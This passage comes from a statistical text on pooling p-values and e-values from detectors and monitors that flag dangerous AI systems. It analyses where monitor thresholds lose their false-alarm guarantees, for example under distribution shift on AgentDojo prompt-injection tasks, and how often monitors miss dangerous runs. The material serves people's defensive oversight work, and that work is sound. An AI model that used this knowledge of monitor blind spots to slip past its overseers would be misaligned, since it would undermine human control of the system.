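- Bonferroni's rule and the mean with r = −4 failed with their thresholds for copies when the tests were not copies. The rates rose quickly as the tests moved further from perfect dependence.

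The last two failures are severe in extreme cases. If a team treats 50 independent p-values as copies of one another and compares the smallest with 0.01, its false alarm rate is 39%. With 200 p-values, the rate is 87%. If the p-values are copies but the team compares their geometric mean with the threshold for independence, the false alarm rate is 26% with 50 p-values and 31% with 200.

The uncorrected Simes, harmonic and Cauchy rules all detected real effects well. The Simes result is the most useful, because its false alarm rate also stayed within the target. A small part of the power of the other two may come from extra false alarms. With 15,000 runs, the standard error of a 1% rate is about 0.08 percentage points, so the simulation can distinguish a false alarm rate of 1.3% from 1%, but not one of 1.05%.

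The simulated tests all have jointly normal statistics with non-negative correlation, a setting where Simes's rule needs no correction. Hommel's rule multiplies the Simes p-value by 4.5 for 50 tests, which protects against patterns of dependence that never occur in the simulation. A team confident that its own tests follow this model can use Simes's rule without the factor. For other teams, the simulation shows how much power they lose by keeping the guarantee if the dependence turns out to be harmless. In the published version of the paper, Chen and colleagues describe this loss as moderate for the Simes, harmonic and Cauchy rules.

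### What 3,170 gene tests show

Chen and colleagues also applied the rules to 3,170 p-values from a study of breast tumours. Each p-value comes from a test of whether one gene is expressed differently in tumours with BRCA1 mutations than in tumours with BRCA2 mutations. For each rule, they repeatedly calculated the combined p-value and removed the smallest p-value from the data, until the combined p-value was no longer significant at the 5% level.

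| Rule | P-values removed before significance was lost |
|---|---|
| All rules with worst-case thresholds | 1 or 2 |
| Bonferroni and the mean with r = −4, assuming independence | Similar to their worst-case versions |
| Simes, assuming independence | About 20 |
| Cauchy, assuming independence | About 70 |
| Harmonic mean, assuming independence | About 110 |
| Geometric mean (Fisher's method), assuming independence | About 400 |

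The first removal provides little information about the rules because the smallest p-value in the data is 0, which makes the Simes value and the harmonic and geometric means 0 too. The second smallest p-value is 1.26 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the 3,169 remaining tests gives 0.040, so Bonferroni's rule still rejects after one removal.

If the rule is valid, the number of removals gives a lower bound on how many genes differ. Suppose the rule still rejects after the 20 smallest p-values are removed, and it also rejected at every earlier step. If 20 or fewer genes really differed, at least 3,150 would be unaffected. Rank by rank, their p-values would be no larger than those left at the step with the same number of genes, where the rule rejected. The rule would then also reject the true claim that none of these genes differ, which a valid 5% test does at most 5% of the time. The team can therefore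 claim with 95% confidence that more than 20 genes differ, although it can't say which ones. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as a lower confidence bound of this kind and note that it generally doesn't control the chance of wrongly selecting a gene.

However, a longer run doesn't show that a test is better, because a rule that always rejected would have the longest run. Nobody knows how many of the 3,170 genes really differ, so we can't tell whether 20, 110 or 400 is closest to the truth. Every run above 2 relies on an assumption about dependence, and genes in the same tumours are often correlated.

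Fisher's method depends most heavily on independence. For 3,170 independent p-values at the 5% level, it rejects when their geometric mean is below about 0.36, whereas the threshold valid under any dependence is 0.018. If 3,170 one-sided z-tests had a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair, Fisher's method would falsely reject more than a third of the time. Two-sided tests are less affected by such a weak correlation, but real genes can be much more strongly correlated.

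The gap between the harmonic mean and the Cauchy test may also be partly artificial. If Chen and colleagues used the same small-level approximation here as in their price table, they compared the harmonic mean with a threshold of about 0.051. The correct threshold for 3,170 independent p-values is about 0.032, which would give a shorter run. P-values near 1 also lower the Cauchy test's result, as section 4 explained.

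### Overlapping samples

For the 2018 version of their paper, Vovk and Wang ran a different simulation from the one in section 3. They used two-sided z-tests at the 5% level and gave every test the same real effect. They varied the share of observations that any two tests had in common and the correlation between the remaining observations. They compared six rules, each with a factor that makes it worst-case valid: Bonferroni's rule, the maximum, and the harmonic, geometric, arithmetic and quadratic means.

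Bonferroni's rule did very well when the tests were independent or moderately related. The arithmetic and quadratic means did well when the tests overlapped heavily and were strongly correlated. The geometric mean did well in most settings, especially with many tests. The harmonic mean and the maximum almost always did poorly.

In the same setting, Bonferroni's combined p-values were also unstable, sometimes very small and sometimes very large, and their average was often the highest of all the rules. Twice the arithmetic mean was much steadier, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on how the tests are related. With a shift of three standard deviations, the expected value of twice the mean is about 0.067 under any dependence. For the same reason, the arithmetic mean can't benefit from independent tests as Bonferroni's rule can.

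The poor result for the harmonic mean seems to conflict with the good power that Chen and colleagues found. A small part of the discrepancy comes from the factor Vovk and Wang used. They multiplied the harmonic mean by 2 × ln K, which is 7.8 for 50 tests, although 6.6 is enough. They also gave every test the same effect, whereas two of Chen and colleagues' scenarios had only a few real effects, which suits rules that focus on the smallest p-values. In the published version of their paper, which uses another simulation, Vovk and Wang recommend the harmonic mean when dependence may be substantial. A power ranking from one simulation is therefore a weak basis for choosing a rule unless the team's own tests resemble the simulated ones.

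### Twenty repetitions of one test

The comparison in *MATCH* has the same limitation. *MATCH* compared seven rules for combining 20 repeated p-values, using simulated probability distributions and three testing problems. The Cauchy test came first, ahead of Bonferroni's rule and the harmonic mean. The other four rules were twice the median, the scaled arithmetic and geometric means, and an average of e-values converted back into a p-value.

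The Cauchy test was the only one of the seven without a worst-case correction, so its lead partly reflects a weaker guarantee. The ranking also depends on how the repetitions work. Each repetition multiplies the prediction errors by new random numbers, which supply nearly all the randomness in the result if the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large. The 20 p-values are then close to independent, even though they come from the same data.

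For 20 independent p-values at the 5% level, guaranteeing validity under any dependence lowers Bonferroni's rejection threshold by a factor of only 1.02. The factor is about 4.2 for the harmonic mean and 13.5 for the geometric mean. The uncorrected Cauchy test keeps its original threshold and still has the correct false alarm rate. These factors therefore predict the order of the top three rules, but they would predict a different order for strongly dependent tests. The comparison doesn't include Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, which would also be approximately valid under independence.

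## Turning AI danger signals into valid p-values and e-values

Every rule for combining p-values requires each one to be valid on its own. Suppose five detectors each give safe systems a p-value of 0.01 or less 3% of the time instead of 1%. Bonferroni's rule at the 5% level could then raise a false alarm on 15% of safe systems. Most detectors, such as probes and graders, return scores rather than p-values, and a score of 0.8 means little until the team compares it with the scores of systems it accepts as safe.

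A well-calibrated probability isn't a p-value either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a verifier, a model that scores another model's work. It assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the other 1%, and both figures are correct. A team that flags every run with a chance of 1% or less will flag about half of the successful runs, whereas the same cutoff on a valid p-value would flag at most 1% of them. This happens because successes are rare and the low-scoring group is so large that it produces about half of them.

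### Ranking a score against a reference set

A reference set is a collection of scores from systems or runs that the team accepts as safe. The rank p-value, also called the conformal p-value, is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + number of reference scores).

The first probe's p-value of 0.003 could come from 999 reference runs, two of which scored at least as high as the new run.

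The proof assumes only that a safe new run is exchangeable with the reference runs. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The p-value is 0.003 or less only if the score is among the top three, which has probability 3/1,000. Ties can only raise the p-value. The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. Without it, one safe run in 1,000 would score above the whole reference set and get a p-value of 0.

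The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score's distribution or on how good the detector is. Even a detector that returns random numbers gives valid p-values, but the resulting test has no power. With n reference scores, the p-value can't be below 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee holds on average over reference sets. With 99 reference scores, a test at the 5% level raises the alarm when the new score is above the fifth-highest reference score. If that reference score is low by chance, the false alarm rate is above 5% for as long as the team uses the set. For continuous scores from independent runs, this happens with about 44% of reference sets of that size. A team that wants more certainty can use a stricter threshold, such as one where the rate exceeds 5% for only one reference set in 20.

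Sharing a reference set also makes p-values dependent. Suppose a team compares two new safe runs with the same 19 reference scores. Each run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above all 19. The chance that both do is 1 in 210, almost twice the 1 in 400 expected under independence. This happens because a reference set with unusually low scores makes both runs look extreme. Fisher's method would overstate this evidence, but the rules for arbitrary dependence remain valid.

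### How exchangeability fails

Exchangeability fails when something other than danger makes the new scores differ from the reference scores. A new model version might represent ordinary requests differently and so raise a probe's scores slightly. Suppose safe systems' scores are normally distributed, the reference set is large, and the new version shifts the scores up by half a standard deviation.

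| Intended false alarm rate | Actual rate after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 |

The relative error grows as the level falls, as it did with the wrong reference distribution in section 4. No combination rule can correct this error, because the rules allow for any dependence between the p-values but not for p-values that are too small.

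A change of users or tasks has the same effect. If the reference runs come from office workers and the new ones from security researchers, harmless questions about malware may score higher than anything in the reference set. Longer tasks give a monitor more chances to produce a high score, so a team that records the highest score in each run can't compare 100-step runs with 10-step reference runs. The team must also keep the reference runs out of the detector's training data, because a detector usually gives lower danger scores to safe runs it was trained on.

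The reference set and the new result must also use the same unit, such as a run or a system. Suppose a team has 200 runs from four safe systems and wants to test a fifth system. The 200 runs show how much runs vary within those four systems, but they give little information about how much safe systems differ from one another. If the team ranks systems instead of runs, it has only four reference scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, or 0.2.

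Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that if each of ten steps in a safe task has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 40% when the steps are independent. If the steps are dependent, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

### Do alarm thresholds keep their stated rates?

Gao tested whether monitors that read a model's activations keep their stated false alarm rates in four settings. The monitors predicted whether an input describes a high-stakes situation, whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output (the AgentDojo benchmark), and whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench). For each monitor, Gao used held-out cases without the target event to set thresholds that, with 95% confidence, would keep the false alarm rate below 5% or 10% on new cases from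 the same distribution. Gao then applied the thresholds unchanged to test cases.

| Setting | Cases for setting the threshold | False alarms, 5% threshold | Detected | False alarms, 10% threshold | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

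The 5% thresholds held in all three settings where Gao could set one. The fourth had only 23 cases, and even the strictest threshold needs 59 to give this assurance at the 5% level. That monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so its false alarm rate of zero is uninformative.

The 10% thresholds failed on AgentDojo. The activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, and the monitors that used visible text or combined text and activations each raised 15. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The model, code and thresholds hadn't changed, but the user tasks were different. Gao concludes that the two sets of cases didn't match, but doesn't isolate the cause.

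The AgentDojo results count false alarms strictly, because the agent attempted each case ten times and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case. The test covers one attack on one small model, and 38 cases had an unsafe attempt, just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. The result still shows that a monitor can lose its guarantee on new tasks from the same benchmark.

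An average false alarm rate can also hide differences between tasks. Both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% threshold came from tasks in the Slack messaging app, where its rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. The 14% is very imprecise because there were so few cases. But a rank p-value guarantees only the average rate, so a team that works mainly in Slack would need a reference set from Slack.

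A monitor that usually scores unsafe attempts above safe ones can still miss them at a low false alarm rate. One AgentDojo monitor gave a random unsafe attempt a higher score than a random safe one 92% of the time, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

### Turning monitor scores into an e-value

The likelihood ratio is a natural e-value for monitor scores, but nobody knows how probable each score is for safe and dangerous runs. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. Their method monitors agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps, and its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. Bayes's rule gives

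likelihood ratio = (odds of failure given the scores) / (odds of failure before seeing the scores).

The classifier, trained on past runs with known outcomes, estimates the odds of failure given the scores. Dividing those odds by the odds of failure among the past runs gives the estimated likelihood ratio. If 20% of past runs failed, the odds among them are 0.25. If the classifier gives a new run an 80% chance of failure, its odds are 4, and the estimated likelihood ratio is 4/0.25 = 16. The division removes the effect of how common failures were in the training data, so the team doesn't need to know how common they will be in use.

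The method repeats this after each step, using all the scores so far. If the ratios were exact, a team testing at level a could stop a run as soon as its ratio reached 1/a, by Ville's inequality.

An estimated ratio may have an expected value above 1 under the null hypothesis, and then it isn't an e-value. If every estimate is 1.5 times too high, the expected value is 1.5, and a threshold of 20 limits the false alarm rate only to 7.5%. The errors are likely to be largest for rare scores. Suppose a score occurs in one safe run in 1,000 and in 2% of dangerous runs, so its true ratio is 20. A training set with 200 safe runs will probably include none with that score, so the classifier may give it a much higher ratio.

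The error matters more if the team multiplies such e-values than if it averages them. The average of five estimated e-values, each with expected value 1.5, also has expected value 1.5. If the five are independent, their product has expected value 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so a threshold of 20 guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 38%.

### Two repairs that use a reference set

A team can rescale the estimated ratio into an exact e-value using n reference runs that were not used to train the classifier. It divides the new run's ratio by the sum of all n + 1 ratios, including the new one, and multiplies the result by n + 1. If the runs are exchangeable, each run's share of the sum has the same expected value. The shares add up to 1, so each expected share is 1/(n + 1), and the rescaled ratio has an expected value of 1.

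If the ratios of 99 reference runs add up to 90, a new run with a ratio of 30 gets an e-value of 100 × 30/120 = 25. If the classifier's estimates were too high and the reference ratios added up to 150, the same run would get 100 × 30/180 = 16.7, which is below the threshold of 20. The team can average these e-values over several detectors, even if the detectors share one reference set.

Sadhuka and colleagues instead keep the estimated ratio and change the threshold. They record the highest ratio that each successful run in a second held-out set reached, and place the threshold near the top of these values. For a target false alarm rate of 40%, they aim for at most 36% and allow a 4% chance that the held-out runs are misleading. The false alarm rate is then at most 40%, however poor the estimates are, provided the new runs come from the same distribution as the held-out runs.

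This method gives a decision, not an e-value, but the team can still pool it with other signals. It can rank the new run's highest ratio among the highest ratios of the held-out runs, which gives a rank p-value for the whole run. It can also convert the alarm into an e-value that equals 1 divided by the target rate if the alarm goes off and 0 otherwise.

### Tests on agents and conversations

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six mathematics and question-answering datasets, with three agents. They used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, over 50 random splits. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, at a target false alarm rate of 40%.

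| Method | False alarm rate | Failed runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, flagged below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score, threshold from held-out runs | 12% | 36% |

The second method also uses a random threshold at the last step, as in section 6. It exceeded its target on four of the six datasets, though by only one point on HotpotQA. E-valuator stayed within its target on all six.

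The power in the last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because that method used much less of its permitted false alarm rate. Target rates such as 40% suit a team that wants to save computing costs by stopping bad runs early. Results at those rates are weak evidence of how the methods would perform at the 1% or 0.1% rates that a team might want for danger signals.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor. Their monitor applies one fixed threshold to the raw safety score and raises the alarm the first time the score falls below it. In one version, they pick the highest threshold for which

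(1 + number of safe reference runs flagged) / (1 + number of safe reference runs)

is at most the target rate. This is the rank p-value rule written as a threshold, with each run represented by its lowest safety score. A second version uses a stricter threshold that holds with high probability over the choice of reference runs.

In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. A third model scored each step of their solutions. All the monitors stayed within their false alarm limits except the version of E-valuator that uses the threshold from Ville's inequality, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits with Mistral. The stricter version of the simple monitor detected about as many wrong answers as E-valuator with its held-out threshold.

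The other tests looked for unsafe conversations in two datasets. In the first, human testers tried to get harmful answers from a model, and a general safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored the conversations. E-valuator with the held-out threshold had the highest power on this dataset, but no monitor detected more than 80% of the unsafe conversations. In the second, FineHarm, the scores came from a classifier trained for the task, and the simple monitors did best, with power close to 100%. The quality of the score therefore mattered more than the choice of monitor. False alarm rates stayed within their limits on both datasets.

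The two studies disagree about which monitors are faster. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator usually stopped failing runs earlier than the other methods. On mathematics problems at a 30% target, for example, it stopped them after 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the others. Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple monitors raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. The studies used different scoring models and measured delay only on the runs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

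### When the null hypothesis fixes the probabilities

Some null hypotheses state a probability directly, so the team doesn't need to estimate a likelihood ratio. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) tests whether forecasting systems are as reliable as claimed. If a system gives 90% intervals, then under the null hypothesis at least 90% of outcomes fall inside them. A bettor who suspects that the true figure is 80% multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 when an outcome falls inside the interval, and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 when it falls outside. The expected factor is 1 if the true coverage is 90% and lower if the coverage is higher, so the test detects only overconfidence, which is the dangerous error here.

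A team would usually check several intervals, such as 50%, 90% and 95%, against the same outcomes, so the results are strongly dependent. Valentin recommends averaging the e-values for the different intervals, which requires no correction. The reported experiments don't test this recommendation, because they use a single 90% interval and multiply the e-values over time.

In one experiment, a robot estimated its position while drifting in a way that its software didn't model. Valentin ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three drift speeds and raised the alarm when the running product passed 20.

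| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

The monitor raised alarms more often and sooner when the drift was faster, but it still missed more than half of the runs with the fastest drift. It raised no alarms at the slowest drift, but this is only weak evidence that its false alarm rate is below 5%, since a monitor with a rate of exactly 5% would have a 36% chance of raising no alarms in 20 runs.

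Multiplying over time also requires the intervals to have 90% coverage at each step given everything that happened before. A robot that is right 90% of the time overall but makes its errors in long streaks doesn't meet this condition.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

A rank p-value tests whether the new system belongs to the reference class, so a system can fail without being dangerous. A new model that writes in an unfamiliar but harmless style may get low p-values from every detector. With enough data, even a trivial difference leads to rejection. Valentin suggests widening the null hypothesis by a fixed tolerance, for example by accepting 90% intervals that cover at least 88% of outcomes. A team could likewise define "safe" as a compliance rate of at most 10% instead of the exact rate of its reference systems.

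The direction of the null hypothesis determines which error the guarantee limits.

| Null hypothesis | Rejecting it means | Error that the guarantee limits | Error that it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Raising an alarm | False alarm | Missed danger |
| The system is dangerous | Clearing the system | False clearance | Failing to clear a safe system |

If the null hypothesis is "safe", a more conservative combination rule also makes alarms rarer for dangerous systems. Suppose danger shifts a detector's normally distributed score by two standard deviations. The detector then misses 36% of dangerous systems at the 5% level. A team that applies Bonferroni's rule to five copies of this detector misses 63%. So the team can't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety unless it knows the power of the test.

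If the null hypothesis is "dangerous", the same conservatism makes false clearances rarer. The reference set then consists of dangerous systems, and low scores are evidence against danger. The p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + n), where k is the number of reference scores at or below the new score and n is the size of the reference set.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses in their method, but they report no experiments on this. Schirmer and colleagues tested this swap with their simple monitor on the mathematics problems. They used wrong solutions to set the threshold so that the monitor would miss at most a chosen share of them. The miss rate stayed within this limit, but the false alarm rate was high when they allowed few misses, and it was higher for Claude than for Mistral.

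This approach needs dangerous runs that are exchangeable with the ones the team is worried about. A team can collect thousands of safe runs, but it may have few dangerous ones, and may have created those on purpose. A system that is dangerous in a new way may score lower than any of these dangerous runs.

A team with both safe and dangerous reference scores can run both tests. Suppose 7 of 99 safe reference scores match or exceed a new system's score. The p-value for the hypothesis that the system is safe is then 8/100 = 0.08. If 9 of 49 dangerous reference scores are at or below the system's score, the p-value for the hypothesis that it is dangerous is 10/50 = 0.20. Neither test rejects at the 5% level, so the evidence doesn't justify raising an alarm or clearing the system, and the team needs a policy for undecided cases.

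The test of safety and the test of danger can also both reject. Suppose two detectors give likelihood ratios of 100 and 0.01 for danger against safety. Their average is about 50, which justifies an alarm. The reciprocals, 0.01 and 100, are e-values against danger, and their average is also about 50, which justifies a clearance. Each test is valid, but a system that gives this result probably resembles neither reference class.

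### Clearing a system of several dangers

Suppose a team wants to show that an AI system can't carry out serious cyberattacks, can't help make biological weapons and doesn't try to evade oversight. The null hypothesis is that at least one of these dangers is present. The team has one p-value for each danger, and a small p-value is evidence that the corresponding danger is absent.

| Danger | p-value against its presence |
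|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.001 |
| Biological weapons | 0.02 |
| Evading oversight | 0.30 |

The combined p-value is the largest of the three, 0.30, so the team can't clear the system at the 5% level. It could do so only if all three p-values were 0.05 or less. Bonferroni's rule would give 0.003, but that is evidence against the claim that all three dangers are present, and rejecting that claim shows only that at least one is absent.

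The team does not need to correct for the number of dangers. Suppose the system has at least one of them, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. To clear it wrongly, the team would need, among other things, a p-value of 0.05 or less for cyberattacks. The probability of this is at most 5%, however that p-value depends on the others. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test. Roger Berger applied it in 1982 to acceptance sampling, where a buyer accepts a product only if it meets several standards. With e-values, the team would instead require the smallest one to be at least 20.

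The threshold for each p-value can't be higher than 0.05, because at that threshold the false clearance rate is already close to 5% when the system has only one of the dangers and the tests for the others almost always come out clear. If the system has two of the dangers and the tests are independent, the rate is at most 0.25%.

Requiring every test to clear a system makes it hard to clear systems that are safe. If each test clears a safe system 80% of the time and the tests are independent, three tests all clear it 51% of the time, and ten tests only 11%. A team that adds dangers to its list therefore needs a more powerful test for each one.

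By contrast, a team that raises an alarm for any one of several dangers needs a correction such as Bonferroni's rule.

A team often has several detectors for each danger and then needs both kinds of rule. Suppose three detectors give p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20 against the hypothesis that a system can carry out cyberattacks, and two detectors give 0.01 and 0.04 against the hypothesis that it can help with biological weapons. The detectors for one danger all test the same hypothesis, so the team combines their p-values with a rule that is valid under any dependence. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.012 for cyberattacks and 0.02 for biological weapons. The combined p-value for the two dangers is the larger of these, 0.02, so the team can clear the system of both at the 5% level. This clearance doesn't cover dangers that the team didn't test.

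## What the conservative rules cost when pooling AI danger signals

Suppose a team applies twenty monitors to each run of an AI system and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm. For a safe system, each monitor's score follows a standard normal distribution. The figures in this example are calculated from that model, not measured.

### Danger that raises every score a little

Suppose danger raises every score by one standard deviation. A single monitor tested at the 1% level then detects only 9% of dangerous runs. Stouffer's method adds the scores of all 20 monitors and divides by √20. If the monitors are independent, the result has a mean of 4.47 for dangerous runs and a threshold of 2.33, so the method detects 98% of them.

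Bonferroni's rule compares each p-value with 0.01/20 = 0.0005, which corresponds to a score of 3.29. Each monitor exceeds that score in 1.1% of dangerous runs. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 1 − 0.989^20, or about 20%.

The 98% is achievable only if the monitors are independent, so the gap between 98% and 20% does not measure the loss from protecting against dependence. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the sum has a variance of 20 + 380 × 0.5 = 210 instead of 20, and Stouffer's method without a correction raises a false alarm on 24% of safe runs.

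| Correlation between monitors | False alarms, Stouffer assuming independence | Detection, Stouffer assuming independence | Detection, Stouffer with the true correlation | Detection, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% | 98% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 90% | 62% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 16.6% | 81% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 75% | 17% | 11% |
| 1 (copies) | 30.1% | 68% | 9% | 1% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected method detects 75% of dangerous runs and Bonferroni's rule detects 11%. A Stouffer test corrected for the known correlation detects 17%, the most that any test with a 1% false alarm rate can achieve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio test has the highest power of all tests with the same false alarm rate. When all scores shift equally and all pairs are equally correlated, the likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the scores, so the corrected Stouffer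 test is the likelihood ratio test. Bonferroni's rule therefore detects only 6 percentage points less than the best possible test, and no test with a 1% false alarm rate could reach 75%.

More monitors would hardly help, because the noise they share never averages out. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of monitors would detect only 18% of dangerous runs.

When the correlation between monitors is only 0.1, a team that knew it would detect 62% of dangerous runs, compared with 18% under Bonferroni's rule. Measuring the dependence therefore helps most when the monitors are weakly correlated.

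### Danger that only one monitor notices

Now suppose the monitors are independent and danger raises only one of the twenty scores, by three standard deviations. Stouffer's method detects only 5% of dangerous runs, because the other nineteen scores add noise to the sum. Bonferroni's rule detects 39%. A team that knew in advance which score would rise could use it alone and detect 75%.

The team could also average e-values. A monitor with score z has an e-value of e^(3z − 4.5), the likelihood ratio for a shift of three standard deviations. At the 1% level, the average of the twenty e-values must reach 100, so their sum must reach 2,000. The other monitors add almost nothing to the sum, so the affected monitor needs a score of about 4.03, which it reaches in 15% of dangerous runs.

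Bonferroni's rule also averages e-values, as section 6 explained, so the difference between 39% and 15% comes from which e-values are averaged. Bonferroni's all-or-nothing e-value jumps to 2,000 when the score reaches 3.29, while the likelihood ratio reaches 2,000 only at 4.03. But the likelihood ratio keeps growing. At a score of 5, the average of the likelihood ratios is about 1,800, which would justify an alarm at much stricter levels, while the average of Bonferroni's e-values is still 100. Bonferroni's rule is the better choice for a team that needs only a verdict at the 1% level.

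If danger instead raises every score by one standard deviation, averaging the likelihood ratios for that shift is almost useless. A single monitor would need a score above 8 to bring the average to 100. If the monitors were independent, the team could multiply the likelihood ratios and detect 89% of dangerous runs.

If the monitors are correlated, a team that knows the correlation can use the gap between one score and the rest (section 7). With a correlation of 0.5 between all pairs, the team can estimate the shared noise in each score from the other nineteen and subtract it. The shift is then about 4.1 standard deviations of the remaining noise, up from 3 before the subtraction. Bonferroni's rule then detects about 80% of dangerous runs, compared with 39% for the unadjusted scores.

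### The cost in reference runs

Rules that treat the monitors separately also need more data, because a rank p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1) with n reference runs. If the team can tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 safe runs and has 20 monitors, Bonferroni's rule sets each monitor's p-value threshold at 1 in 200,000. No monitor can then trigger the alarm unless the team has about 200,000 safe reference runs.

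With only 9,999 reference runs, each p-value is at least 0.0001 and Bonferroni's combined p-value is at least 0.002, so the rule can't raise an alarm even if all twenty monitors score the new run above every reference run. Twice the mean of the p-values can't fall below 0.0002, which is still too high. Averages of the rescaled e-values from section 8 are also limited, because each e-value is at most n + 1. If only one monitor reacts, the average can't reach 10,000 without about 200,000 reference runs.

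The team needs far fewer runs if it uses a single combined score. It can add up the twenty scores for each of 9,999 safe runs and for the new run, then raise the alarm if the new run's total is the highest. By the ranking argument in section 8, a safe run triggers this alarm with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

This is an average over reference sets. With 9,999 runs, about 37% of reference sets give a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 1 in 10,000. To be 95% sure that the rate stays within the budget, the team needs about 30,000 runs for the combined score. The same assurance for twenty separate thresholds at once would take about 1.2 million runs by the union bound.

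*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) gives a procedure for choosing the stricter cutoff when a larger reference set is not available. For continuous scores, the true false alarm rate varies across reference sets according to a beta distribution, so the procedure can search for the loosest cutoff that meets the target with the desired confidence. To be 90% confident of a false alarm rate of at most 5%, a team with 100 reference runs must test at about 2%, flagging a new score only if it is among the 2 most extreme of 101. With 1,000 runs the cutoff is the 41 most extreme of 1,001, or about 4.1%, and with 10,000 it is the 472 most extreme of 10,001, or about 4.7%.

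### Ranking one combined score

Reehorst and Schniter's method is an example of joint calibration, which combines all the monitors' results into one score and ranks it against the same combined score for each reference run. Joint calibration works with any combining formula, including Fisher's, Stouffer's, the harmonic mean and the average of likelihood ratios. The team doesn't need to know the correlation between monitors, because the reference runs already reflect it. If two monitors tend to react to the same harmless oddity, the combined scores of the reference runs will vary more, and the threshold will be higher.

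In the twenty-monitor example, a large reference set would therefore give Stouffer's formula the power in the column for the true correlation, whatever that correlation is. If the monitors are independent and the false alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, Stouffer's formula would detect 77% of the runs in which every score rises by one standard deviation, while Bonferroni's rule would detect 0.6%. If the correlation were 0.5, no test at that false alarm rate could detect more than 1% of those runs.

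Joint calibration also makes averaged e-values less conservative. In the case where one of the twenty independent monitors reacts to danger, the average of the likelihood ratios reaches 100 in about 0.06% of safe runs, far below the permitted 1%. With a threshold set from reference runs, the average would detect at least as many dangerous runs as Bonferroni's 39%, because it is the likelihood ratio for danger that affects one randomly chosen monitor (section 5). However, the calibrated result would be a p-value, so the team could no longer average it with e-values.

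A team that doesn't know which pattern to expect can choose a formula that responds to both, such as using the smaller of Stouffer's and Bonferroni's p-values as the combined score. Even the simple hedge from section 3, which gives each method half of the 1% budget, would detect about 97% of dangerous runs if every independent monitor reacts a little, and about 32% if one reacts strongly. In those two cases, Stouffer alone would detect 98% and 5%, and Bonferroni alone would detect 20% and 39%.

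The formula must treat the new run and the reference runs alike. Reehorst and Schniter convert each score to a z-score using the training data, and rank the combined scores on a separate validation set. If a team used one set of runs for both steps, those runs would help define their own z-scores, but the new run would not help define its own. The team could fix this by computing the ranks within a pool that includes the new run. The team must also choose the formula and any weights without looking at the reference scores, or it might pick a formula that happens to give the reference runs unusually low totals.

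The main assumption is that a safe new run is exchangeable with the reference runs in all twenty scores taken together. An update could break this assumption without changing any single monitor's distribution, for example by giving several monitors the same grader and so making their scores more correlated. Separately calibrated monitors combined with Bonferroni's rule would still keep the false alarm rate within its limit. A Stouffer threshold calibrated at 1 in 10,000 on independent monitors would raise a false alarm on 12.6% of safe runs if the correlation rose to 0.5. If the threshold were calibrated at a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 0.6 would triple the false alarm rate to about 3 in 10,000.

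### When joint calibration is impossible

Joint calibration needs runs that every monitor has scored. If one laboratory tests a system with a probe and another tests it with a grader on different tasks, no such runs exist. The laboratories may also publish only their p-values or refuse to share transcripts. Each can calibrate its own monitor, but neither set of reference scores shows how the two monitors' scores vary together.

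The same problem arises for evaluations that a team can't repeat thousands of times. A red-team exercise in which experts spend weeks trying to misuse a system might produce one result per system. A new monitor that reads activations can't score old runs if the team saved only the text of those runs.

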